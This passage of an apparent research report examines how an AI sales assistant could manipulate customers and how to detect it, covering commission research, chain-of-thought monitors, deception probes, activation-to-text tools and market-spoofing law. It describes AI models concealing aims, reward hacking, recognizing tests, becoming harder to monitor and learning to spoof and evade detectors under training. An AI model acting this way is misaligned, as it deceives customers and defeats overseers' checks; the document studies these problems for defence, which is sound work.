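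The costs firms reported in the FCA's 2020 evaluation help explain why they prefer wealthy clients. Taking on a new client costs about £1,000, however much the client has to invest. At the average initial charge of 2.4%, a client with £10,000 brings in £240, and a client needs about £42,000 for the initial charge alone to cover the £1,000. Most people without an adviser expected to pay no more than £250. Commission doesn't reduce the cost of providing advice, but it hides the price and can let firms use the profit from some sales to cover conversations that lose money.

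The share of UK adults who had received regulated advice in the previous year nevertheless grew from about 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020. The FCA's *Understanding financial advice market*, based on a 2025 survey of firms and other data, puts it at around 9%. Over a similar period, the share of adults who may have needed advice but didn't get it rose from 25% to 29%, or 15.8 million people, according to Financial Planning Today's *16m people may not be getting the financial advice they need*. Neither trend is strong evidence about the ban's effects, since both compare years after it began. The UK is now trying to help people who go without advice through "targeted support", which lets firms make specific suggestions without giving full advice. The FCA's *Millions of people set to get extra help with investments* estimates that at least 18 million people could be offered it over a decade.

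An AI assistant costs far less per conversation than a human adviser, so the gap should be smaller. But if sales commissions pay for the bank's assistant, removing them may lead the bank to charge for it or offer it only to rich customers.

### A duty to put the client first

Variable annuities are retirement products whose value depends on underlying investments. Insurers usually pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) estimated that annuity sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

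In 2016 the US Department of Labor moved to hold brokers who gave retirement advice to a fiduciary standard, a legal duty to act in the client's interest. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%. A court struck the rule down in 2018, before it took full effect, so firms preparing for the rule accounted for much of the drop.

The result suggests that a regulator can weaken the effect of commissions without banning them. It does not clearly favor conduct duties over incentive rules, however, because a firm that expects lawsuits over biased advice also has a reason to change how it pays its brokers. A fall in sales of expensive products is also only indirect evidence that clients ended up better off.

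The four-to-one estimate suggests a test for the bank's assistant. A tester could raise the commission on a washing machine by €10 and measure how much more often the assistant recommends it, then restore the commission and cut the price by €10. If the first change raises the recommendation rate by eight percentage points and the second by two, the assistant responds four times as strongly to the bank's interests as to the customer's. The test would work only if the assistant has access to the commission. If it learned during training to favor certain brands, changing the commission afterwards would have no effect, and the tester would have to check whether those brands used to pay the highest commissions.

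### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure seems less intrusive than a ban and costs little. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested it with a guessing game. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance, and advisers who had examined the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, others when it was high. The experimenters disclosed the second group's conflict of interest to only some of the estimators.

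People who knew about the conflict of interest didn't discount the advice enough, and advisers exaggerated more when they knew the people they were advising had been warned. Suppose an adviser would have overstated a value by €10 and now overstates it by €20. If the client subtracts an extra €5 because of the warning, the client's estimate is €5 further from the truth than it would have been without the warning.

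The researchers give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel morally entitled to exaggerate, and one who expects the client to discount the advice has a strategic reason to inflate it. Disclosure can also put pressure on clients. In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure could reduce people's trust in the advice and still make them feel obliged to follow it, because refusing would hurt the adviser's interests.

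Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these studies make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think a disclosed conflict remains dangerous in medicine, where the biased person is often sincere.

Only some of this applies to the bank's assistant. There is no reason to expect a language model to feel morally entitled to exaggerate, but training could still teach it to exaggerate strategically, because stronger claims will earn more reward if warned customers discount mild ones. The bank should therefore test the assistant with the disclosure in place, rather than add "we earn a commission on this product" to a finished system and assume that nothing else will change.

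### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

The strongest challenge to commission rules comes from a Canadian study, *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021), which compared advisers' recommendations with how they invested their own savings. A 2017 version, summarized in CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*, covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two large firms between 1999 and 2013.

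Commissions can't be the whole explanation for costly advice, because most advisers bought expensive, actively managed funds for themselves as well as selling them to clients. They also traded often, bought funds that had recently done well and diversified too little, just as they advised their clients to do. Adjusted for risk, the advisers' net returns were about −3% a year, similar to their clients'. Before fees, the advisers did slightly worse than the clients.

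The simplest explanation for these portfolios is that the advisers believed their own advice. Owning the same funds as their clients could have helped them sell, but they continued to invest this way after they left the industry and had no clients to convince.

Conflicts of interest still had some effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves, but that most of the differences in how much advisers earned from clients came from differences in their beliefs. This doesn't contradict the annuity study, which covers a different product in a different country. A market can contain both brokers who follow the commission and brokers who would recommend the same product without it.

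Commissions may also have helped to create advisers' beliefs. A firm that depends on commissions has reason to hire people who like active funds and to train new advisers to recommend those funds, and skeptics may be more likely to quit. In that case a ban would change the advice slowly, as firms hired and trained different people. Stopping one adviser's commission would do little, because the adviser would go on recommending the same funds in good faith.

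A rule about aims would miss these advisers too, since they were trying to help. A duty to act in the client's best interest might not change their behavior either, because they presumably thought they were already doing so. Measuring effects would reveal the poor returns. A specific rule about means could also help, whether the adviser is greedy or mistaken. For instance, it could require advisers to show every client the cost and record of a cheap index fund beside those of the fund they recommend.

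An AI assistant that learned to praise active funds by imitating marketing copy would be in a similar position.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A regulator can read an adviser's contract and add up the payments. AI developers don't publish the rewards they use in training, so a rule on training incentives would need to give regulators the right to inspect those rewards.

Commissions and training rewards also differ in timing. A commission gives an adviser a reason to recommend a product only while it is paid. A training reward changes the model itself, so the bank could cancel every commission and still have an assistant that sells as though they existed. The Canadian advisers show that people's habits can also outlast incentives, but the bank can go back to an earlier version of the assistant and retrain it without the reward, which no regulator can do with people.

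A human adviser receives the commission personally, while a sale made by an AI assistant pays the company that runs it. The money affects the model only if the company lets it influence training, instructions or the choice between versions. A company can therefore accept commissions and promise to keep them from influencing the model, much as a brokerage could accept commissions and pay its advisers a fixed salary. Even if the promise is sincere, commissions might still affect which model version the company chooses, just as they might affect which advisers the brokerage promotes.

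### Advertising and commissions in AI assistants

AI companies have begun to make promises of this kind. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said the ads would be labeled and separate from the answers, and would not influence them. This arrangement resembles the brokerage with salaried advisers. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads and paid product placement, which resembles a commission ban.

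Sales commissions are closer to the bank's case. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products within ChatGPT, and charged the merchant a fee for each purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed.

An outsider could check part of OpenAI's promise about advertising by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads. If the accounts with ads received more favorable answers about advertisers, the separation between ads and answers would have failed. Equally favorable answers would be weaker evidence that the separation had worked, because both accounts may use the same model. If advertising revenue had influenced that model's training, every user would get the same biased answers, including those who pay to avoid ads.

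To rule this out, an auditor would need access to OpenAI's training and selection criteria, just as it would to check the Model Spec's promise about revenue. The UK's experience suggests that the auditor should also look for the equivalent of the percentage fee. A company that earns nothing when its assistant recommends a particular brand can still earn more when people talk to the assistant for longer and see more ads, or when they buy a new washing machine instead of keeping their old one.

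## Can a model's aims be read from its reasoning and internal activity?

An auditor who knows everything a company rewarded in training still doesn't know what its model learned to aim for. The bank's assistant might mention low stock because it expects a sale to follow, or because it copied the phrase from a shop's website. A tester can change what works on customers and watch whether the assistant adapts, but this takes many staged conversations and reveals a general tendency, not why the assistant made the particular remark a customer complained about.

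More direct evidence might come from the reasoning the assistant wrote before it replied, or from its internal activity (the numbers it computed while replying). Researchers read those numbers with either a probe, which turns them into a score, or a tool that translates them into text.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read it for signs of a bad aim. If the bank's assistant writes that the customer is wavering and that a deadline might close the sale, and then invents a deadline, the bank hardly needs a theory of intent to recognize the manipulation.

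A model's written reasoning can be easy to read and still misleading. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer). It treats faithfulness (whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer) as a separate question. For example, an assistant could write a clear and complete argument for a warranty that it would have recommended even without that argument.

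Finding a bad aim stated in the assistant's reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence that it has the aim than finding no such statement is that it doesn't. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that the assistant is or isn't using scarcity to push sales. If it is, a monitor finds that aim stated in its reasoning 30% of the time. If it isn't, the monitor mistakenly reports such a statement 1% of the time. A reported statement raises the probability of a bad aim from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01), or about 97%. If the monitor reports none, the probability falls only to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.99), or about 41%.

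The 30% in this example is likely to fall. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported, reassuringly, that models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. Since then, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) have both concluded that models' behavior is becoming harder to monitor. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some properties that monitors rely on are weakening faster than expected.

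None of this evidence shows how often written reasoning reveals a bad aim. Wang and co-authors, who did the OpenAI study, measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how much they can control its content. They call these measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write down its reasons.

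Sales talk is a hard case for this kind of monitoring. A model may need to write many steps to solve a difficult equation, but it can say that only two machines are left without writing any. The remark also looks the same whether it is a helpful warning or a trick, so a monitor with access only to the reply has little evidence of which it is. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue, as it is here.

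### How a probe works

A probe doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. As a language model processes each word or part of a word, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that turns one of these lists into a score. To build one for deception, researchers would do the following:

1. They collect labeled examples, such as replies in which the model lied and replies in which it was honest.
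2. They record the activations at a chosen layer of the network while the model produces each reply.
3. They fit a linear classifier. If h is the list of activations, the score is w · h + b, where w holds one weight for each number and b is a constant. Fitting chooses w and b so that the deceptive examples score high and the honest ones low.
4. They average the scores over each reply and choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more deception and produces more false alarms.

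In the last step, researchers usually use conversations they believe are harmless. To get a false-alarm rate of 1%, they set the threshold at the score that only 1% of those conversations exceed.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested this method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple material, such as statements Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct made when told to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, their probe flagged 95–99% of the deceptive replies. They still considered this too weak to be a robust defense.

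*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) proved harder for lie detectors. It contains more than 72,000 lies and honest replies from four models, and varies both the model's reason for lying and what the lie is about. The detectors tested, including probes, consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could recognize from the transcript alone. The bank would most want a probe for those cases, since it can already catch a false deadline by checking its own list of offers.

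A probe learns whatever distinguishes the honest examples from the dishonest ones in its training data. If most of the dishonest examples involve selling something, it may learn to recognize sales talk and flag honest sales conversations too. The 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary chats wouldn't show this problem, so the bank would have to set its threshold using honest sales conversations.

### Manipulation without a lie

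Even a perfect lie detector would miss an assistant that picks three of ten repair reports to make a machine look unreliable and describes them truthfully, because the assistant says nothing false. A deception detector might do better, depending on how its designers defined deception. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a survey of the field, notes that only some of the work on lie and deception detectors includes intent in the definition.

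Nobody seems to have published a test of a probe for manipulation as distinct from lying. The nearest work is *How Do LLMs Persuade?* by Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, listed in Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts*. They trained probes to recognize whether persuasion succeeded, which strategy the persuader used, and the personality of the person being persuaded. An honest adviser's conversation has these features too. The researchers suggest studying manipulation in later work.

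Companies are also developing probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Goodfire, which sells tools of this kind, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). Such a probe might not react when the bank's assistant hurries a customer into a purchase, because the bank rewards the assistant for sales, so it isn't cheating by making one this way.

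Labeling the training examples would be the hard part of building a manipulation probe. The examples would need to include the same true remark made for different reasons, such as "only two left" said to spare a customer disappointment and said to stop her comparing prices. Researchers could produce these examples by instructing the model to pursue one aim or the other. But the probe might then learn to detect the instruction rather than the aim, and so miss an assistant that had picked up the tactic in training without being instructed to use it.

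### Turning activity into text

A probe can detect only what its designers trained it to detect. *LatentQA* describes a more flexible method, which trains a second language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. A tester could ask what the assistant expects the customer to do next. But the training requires examples with known answers, and a leading question can produce a plausible but unfounded answer.

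Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original list. If h is the original and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimizes the average of

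‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between them. A description earns reward if it helps the reconstructor get close to h. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. Anthropic explains that nobody can check a description directly against the activations, because nobody knows what thoughts they encode. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

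The descriptions contain many false claims. When the model reads a text about Korean historical records, for example, the description might name a source the text never mentions. Claims are more often true when they concern general themes rather than specific details, or when they recur from one word to the next. But researchers could establish this only for claims about the text the model was reading, because they couldn't check claims about the model's own thinking in the same way.

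Two of the study's experiments directly concern a model's aims. In one, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as the result and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A different technique supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer more than on the tool's.

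The bank could use the same distinction. If descriptions of the assistant's activity mention a false deadline only as the assistant states it, the assistant may just be registering that the statement is false. A plan is more likely if the descriptions mention the customer's hesitation and the expected sale several sentences before the assistant states the deadline.

In the other experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then rewrote the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This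 is better evidence than a description alone because changing the supposed reason also changed the behavior.

Because single descriptions are unreliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using them to form hypotheses and then checking those with other methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words. The team considers inspecting activations directly more urgent now because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

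### Checking a test against known aims

It is unclear how anyone could check the conclusions drawn from any of these methods about a model's aims. Thermometer makers could test their instruments in boiling water, but nobody has independent access to a model's aims.

Behavior isn't a dependable check either, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become better at recognizing them. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

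One partial solution is to change something that should affect the hidden state and check whether the measurement changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Their descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned such suspicion more often in tests than in most real conversations, and making the tests more realistic tended to reduce these mentions. This supports using the measure to compare conditions, but a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time. In one test, the model expressed suspicion in its written reasoning more often than the descriptions mentioned it, perhaps because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long reply.

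The other solution is to train a model to have a known aim and see whether a tester can discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained for this purpose. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in the reward models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so.

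AI agents then investigated the model without being told its aim. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activity sometimes identified the aim, even without access to the model's training data. Agents with an older tool, which breaks activity into a fixed set of concepts, did no better than agents without it. However, descriptions taken from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the aim that connected them.

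Methods that find a planted aim may not find one that a model develops on its own. The Haiku model had read about its biases in plain English, so its network presumably represented them in a form that was easy to translate back into English. The bank's assistant would have learned from thousands of purchases, and might have no such representation of what it was doing.

Training may also fail to give a model the intended aim. Suppose the bank rewards one assistant for sales and another for how accurate customers' estimates become, to see whether a probe can tell the assistants apart. The sales reward creates an incentive, but the first assistant might only have learned to repeat a few phrases. Before using it as an example of a manipulative aim, the bank should check that it changes tactics when customers stop responding to its usual ones. If the probe then told the assistants apart, its results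 would match a behavioral test on two assistants, which is useful but well short of proof that it can read aims.

### Why most alarms may be false

A test that performs well on a balanced set of examples can still be wrong most of the time in use, because honest conversations greatly outnumber manipulative ones. Suppose a test catches 95% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative. Among a million conversations:

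- 1,000 are manipulative, and the test flags 950 of them.
- 999,000 are not, and the test flags 49,950 of them.

That makes 50,900 alarms, of which 950, or about 1.9%, are right. In general, if a share m of conversations is manipulative, the test catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of alarms that are right is

dm / (dm + f(1 − m)).

| Manipulative conversations | Caught | Others wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
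|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 5% | 68% |

If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, about 9% of alarms would be right at the detection rates that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for deception. Reducing false alarms would do far more to make alarms for manipulation reliable than catching every manipulative conversation would.

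The bank could run a second test on the flagged conversations. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would leave 3,400 alarms, and about 27% of them would be correct. But a probe and a translation tool that read the same activations may well give wrong results on the same conversations. Checking the stock records would be a more independent second test.

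How much false alarms matter depends on how the bank responds to them. Reporting an assistant to a regulator on evidence that is wrong 98% of the time would be unreasonable, but the bank might reasonably have the assistant rewrite a flagged reply using only product data, since this does little harm if the original was honest.

Counting alarms over many conversations can also reveal a change between versions of the assistant, even when no single alarm is convincing. If the share of manipulative conversations rose from 0.1% to 1%, the share flagged would rise from 5.09% to 5.9%. A million conversations are more than enough to detect that difference. But a change in writing style could raise the false-alarm rate by the same amount, so the bank would need to recheck the test on honest conversations with each new version.

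### Training against the test

If a developer deducts reward in training whenever a test flags manipulative aims, the model can avoid the penalty either by losing those aims or by changing its reasoning or internal activity so that the test no longer detects them. The penalty doesn't favor one over the other, because both remove it. But if the model is also rewarded for sales, and manipulation increases them, keeping the aims and changing to pass the test earns more reward. A bank, for example, may end up with an assistant that manipulates customers and passes the test.

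*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may make that reasoning less faithful, though such rewards might also teach the model to reason more safely. Rewarding only how its answers look may also change the reasoning, because the same network often produces both.

Detectors based on internal activity face the same risk. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that such detectors could help produce well-behaved models, as well as catch bad ones, if they still work when models are trained against them. No one has yet validated a detector for manipulation, so its resistance to such training can't be measured.

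In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a way to improve written reasoning without training against a monitor. They reward a model when its reasoning helps a reader predict its answer. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in every case. However, reasoning can help a reader predict an answer without revealing the model's aim. If the assistant writes "I'll mention that only two are left" and then does so, a reader could predict the reply from the reasoning but still not know why the assistant chose that remark.

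A developer can also spoil a test without using it as a reward. Suppose the bank discards every version of its assistant that fails and retrains until one passes. If the sales reward keeps producing manipulative versions and the test misses 5% of them, the chance that at least one passes within 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%, assuming the errors are independent. If one does, the bank releases a manipulative assistant that has passed the test.

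It is safer to respond to an alarm by finding and fixing its cause, such as a sales reward or a badly worded instruction. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cautions that even this may favor models whose reasoning reveals less over many rounds of training. The bank should therefore keep at least one test that it doesn't use to train the assistant or choose between versions, and put someone who isn't paid for sales in charge of it.

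## What market manipulation law shows about requiring intent

A court needs much stronger evidence of a bad aim to send someone to prison than the weak evidence on which the bank can rewrite a reply. Trading law has to deal with the problem of proving intent because the same order can be honest or manipulative depending on why the trader placed it. This makes it a good test of rules that depend on intent, including when software does the trading.

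### The same order, honest or not

Traders on an exchange place orders to buy or sell at a stated price. The order book shows other traders the orders that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose buyers are bidding for 300 shares at €9.99 each and sellers are offering 300 at €10.01. Ana owns 100 shares and offers them at €10.02. She then places an order to buy 5,000 shares at €9.98.

Buy orders now make up 93% of the shares in the book, up from 43%. Programs that trade on such imbalances predict that the price will rise, so they buy the cheaper shares and then Ana's. She cancels her order for 5,000. She has made €3 more than she would have by selling immediately at €9.99, and she can repeat the trick thousands of times.

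This is spoofing, which US law defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, meaning before anyone trades against the order. If Ben places the same order because he wants 5,000 shares, then cancels it a second later because of bad news, he has done nothing wrong. Ana's order contains no false statement, since anyone could have sold her the shares until she cancelled. Formal tests of intent easily distinguish the two traders. If a buyer for her 100 shares were guaranteed, Ana would have no reason to place the large order, but Ben would still place his.

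### What US law requires

Futures are contracts to buy or sell something, such as corn or copper, at a set price on a later date. The main US rules against manipulating these markets differ in the state of mind they require.

| Rule | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation | Causing an artificial price | Specific intent to do so |
| Fraud and deception | Using or attempting a manipulative or deceptive scheme | Intent or recklessness |
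| Spoofing | Placing an order | Intent to cancel it before execution |

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these markets. The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) lists four things it must prove in a case of price manipulation:

1. The accused could influence market prices.
2. The accused specifically intended to create a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand.
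3. The price was artificial.
4. The accused caused it.

Someone can violate the fraud rule by acting recklessly, even if they don't affect prices. The CFTC defines recklessness as falling so far short of normal care that the person could hardly have failed to realize what they were doing. Negligence and honest mistakes don't violate the rule.

Spoofing doesn't require a price effect either, but the trader must already intend to cancel the order when placing it. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) quotes CFTC guidance that reckless trading is not spoofing.

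When the CFTC wrote its rules on fraud and price manipulation, Senator Carl Levin suggested requiring traders to show that their conduct was not manipulative. An association of fuel sellers wanted firms with automated trading systems to keep logs and flag significant changes to their code. The CFTC kept the burden of proof on the accuser and declined to add special duties for automated trading, though it said poor supervision could count as evidence of a violation.

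Another problem is that a company's knowledge may be spread among its employees. At the bank, one person might know that the reward favors sales and another that the assistant invents deadlines. US courts disagree about whether to combine such knowledge when deciding what a company knew. The CFTC refused to rule out combining it, because the practice gives companies a reason to maintain good internal communication and controls.

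### How prosecutors proved intent in the Coscia case

Michael Coscia earned $1.4 million in about ten weeks of 2011 by trading futures with two programs he had commissioned. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Judge Ripple, 2017), the appeal ruling that upheld his conviction, describes one of his copper trades. A program offered a few contracts for sale above the market price and placed much larger buy orders at rising prices. After selling five contracts, it placed sell orders for 184, bought five back at a lower price and cancelled the large orders. All this took about two-thirds of a second.

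Coscia said his orders were real and that other traders could accept them. His lawyers also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so cancelling an order proves little.

The programmer gave damaging testimony that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The program cancelled large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, when another trader accepted part of one, or when the small order had gone through. Coscia had no similar rule to stop other traders from accepting the small orders.

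The trading records fitted this account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of his small orders but 0.08% of his large ones. About 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. Ripple concluded that no single fact necessarily proved spoofing, but that the jury could infer intent from all the evidence together. The court upheld a three-year prison sentence.

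The ruling also explains why some orders that cancel themselves are legal. A "fill-or-kill" order disappears unless someone accepts all of it immediately, but the trader who places it wants it to be accepted. Coscia never wanted anyone to accept his large orders.

Much of this evidence would be missing if a learning algorithm had found the strategy. The trading record could look the same, but no programmer could testify about a decoy, and there might be no readable rule for cancelling orders. A prosecutor could show that the large orders served to move the price, but not that any person meant them to.

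### The European approach

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), relies less on intent. Under Article 12, an order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The article explicitly covers algorithms that place and cancel orders, so it could apply to Ana's order even if a program had placed it and nobody had planned to mislead.

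Ben's order might send a misleading signal too. Traders have a defense if they show they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. An annex to the European Union regulation lists signs of manipulation for regulators to consider, but these are not necessarily proof on their own.

Reasons still matter under this rule, but the trader has to supply them, much as Levin wanted in the United States. If nobody can explain why an algorithm placed a misleading order, the prosecutor loses the case under the US spoofing rule, while the firm may lose its defense under Article 12. The EU's AI Act is partly similar, because it covers a technique's effect as well as its objective.

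*Article 5 Market manipulation* (2014), part of an EU directive, requires member states to make manipulation a crime "at least in serious cases and when committed intentionally". It also omits the words "likely to give", so this minimum covers orders that actually send a false signal, not those only likely to send one. The EU can therefore act against misleading conduct without proving intent, but it requires criminal penalties only for serious, intentional cases.

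### Programs that learn to manipulate markets

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) tested whether a program rewarded only for profit would discover manipulation. The program traded one stock in a simulated market with 900 other traders. At each of 800 moments, it could buy a share, sell a share or do nothing.

The program learned through a process modeled on evolution. It started with 10,000 random sequences of trades, kept the 400 most profitable, and recombined and randomly changed the others. It repeated this for 1,500 generations. The best sequence began with heavy buying, which raised the price. Simulated trend-following traders then kept pushing the price up, and the program sold its shares to them at a profit.

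The program was not spoofing, because it made real trades and cancelled nothing. Under the US rule on price manipulation, a human who did the same would be guilty only if they had a specific intent to create an artificial price.

Mizuta also ran a version in which the program's trades had no effect on prices, much as in backtesting, where developers test a strategy on historical prices. In this version, the program learned to buy when the stock was cheap compared with its underlying value, and it did not manipulate the market. In a causal influence diagram, preventing the trades from affecting prices removes the path from the program's trades through other traders' behavior to its profit. The incentive to manipulate could return if the firm later retrained the program on the results of live trading.

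Mizuta ran the full learning process only once, and the simulated market repeated itself exactly each time. The program had therefore found a profitable list of trades for one particular market, not a strategy it could use elsewhere. The experiment shows that manipulation can emerge without anyone asking for it, but not how often this would happen.

Byrd studied spoofing in a more detailed market simulation. The learning program's reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for every request it sent to the exchange. It could buy immediately, bid slightly below the current price, sell, cancel its orders or wait. It learned that spoofing was the most profitable strategy without being told to spoof.

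Byrd had already trained a detector to recognize spoofing from sequences of 20 actions by a hand-written spoofing program. If r is the profit from a successful trade and s is the detector's score from 0 to 1, the learning program now received

r × (1 − s).

A $100 profit with a score of 0.9 would count as $10. Byrd also used the detector to make suspicious actions less likely. With this guidance, the program avoided spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have by spoofing.

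Training against a detector can teach a program to evade it. *The Agentic Regulator* describes an order-placing model that learned to spoof and to disguise this as market making, the legitimate business of offering to both buy and sell. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that as Wang and Wellman refined their detectors, a spoofing strategy could adapt to evade them but became less effective at spoofing.

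In a simulation with complete records, Byrd's hand-written spoofer hurt programs that predicted prices from the order book. It indirectly helped other traders, probably because those programs had been exploiting them. Even with such records, anyone applying a rule based on total losses would have to decide whether those gains could excuse the deception.

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) concludes from this and other research that spoofing by trading agents arises often, makes markets less efficient and increases volatility. This finding is about simulations, whose designers choose how other traders react and what the agent can do. Byrd's program could learn to spoof only because it could place orders that waited in the order book and then cancel them.

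### Who is responsible when nobody planned it

In *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, Scopino (2014) points out that the law recognizes a guilty state of mind only in humans. If a self-learning program starts to spoof and nobody at the firm has the required intent, its conduct may be legal even though the same conduct by a person would be illegal. The same applies to "banging the close", in which a trader makes many trades just before the market closes to influence the final price.

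The gap should narrow once someone notices the pattern. A manager who then keeps the program running can hardly claim ignorance, so at least the fraud rule might apply. But this also gives a cynical firm a reason not to examine its program too closely.

Scopino's solution is a duty of supervision. An existing CFTC rule requires registered firms to supervise their employees diligently, and courts seem to judge diligence by what a reasonable firm would do. The CFTC has applied the rule to currency dealers who failed to supervise the staff responsible for trading platforms that systematically disadvantaged customers. Applying it did not require deciding what the software intended. However, the rule covers only registered firms and doesn't let injured traders sue. Scopino suggests that Congress could create an explicit duty to supervise automated systems and allow private lawsuits.

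Other legal scholars have proposed larger changes. Yavar Bathaee, in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), favors a sliding scale that keeps the law's usual tests of intent where people supervise a transparent system and relaxes them where a system is opaque or runs on its own. Gina-Gail Fletcher, in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), would no longer require a guilty state of mind for manipulation by algorithms. Yesha Yadav is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that intent, negligence and strict liability (liability regardless of fault) all fit algorithmic trading badly.

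The choice of standard matters most when a firm did not plan the manipulation. The table shows the likely result if a firm's program learns to place orders like Ana's.

| Standard | Firm planned it | Firm never tested for it | Firm tested carefully but missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Recklessness | Liable | Depends how obvious the risk was | Not liable |
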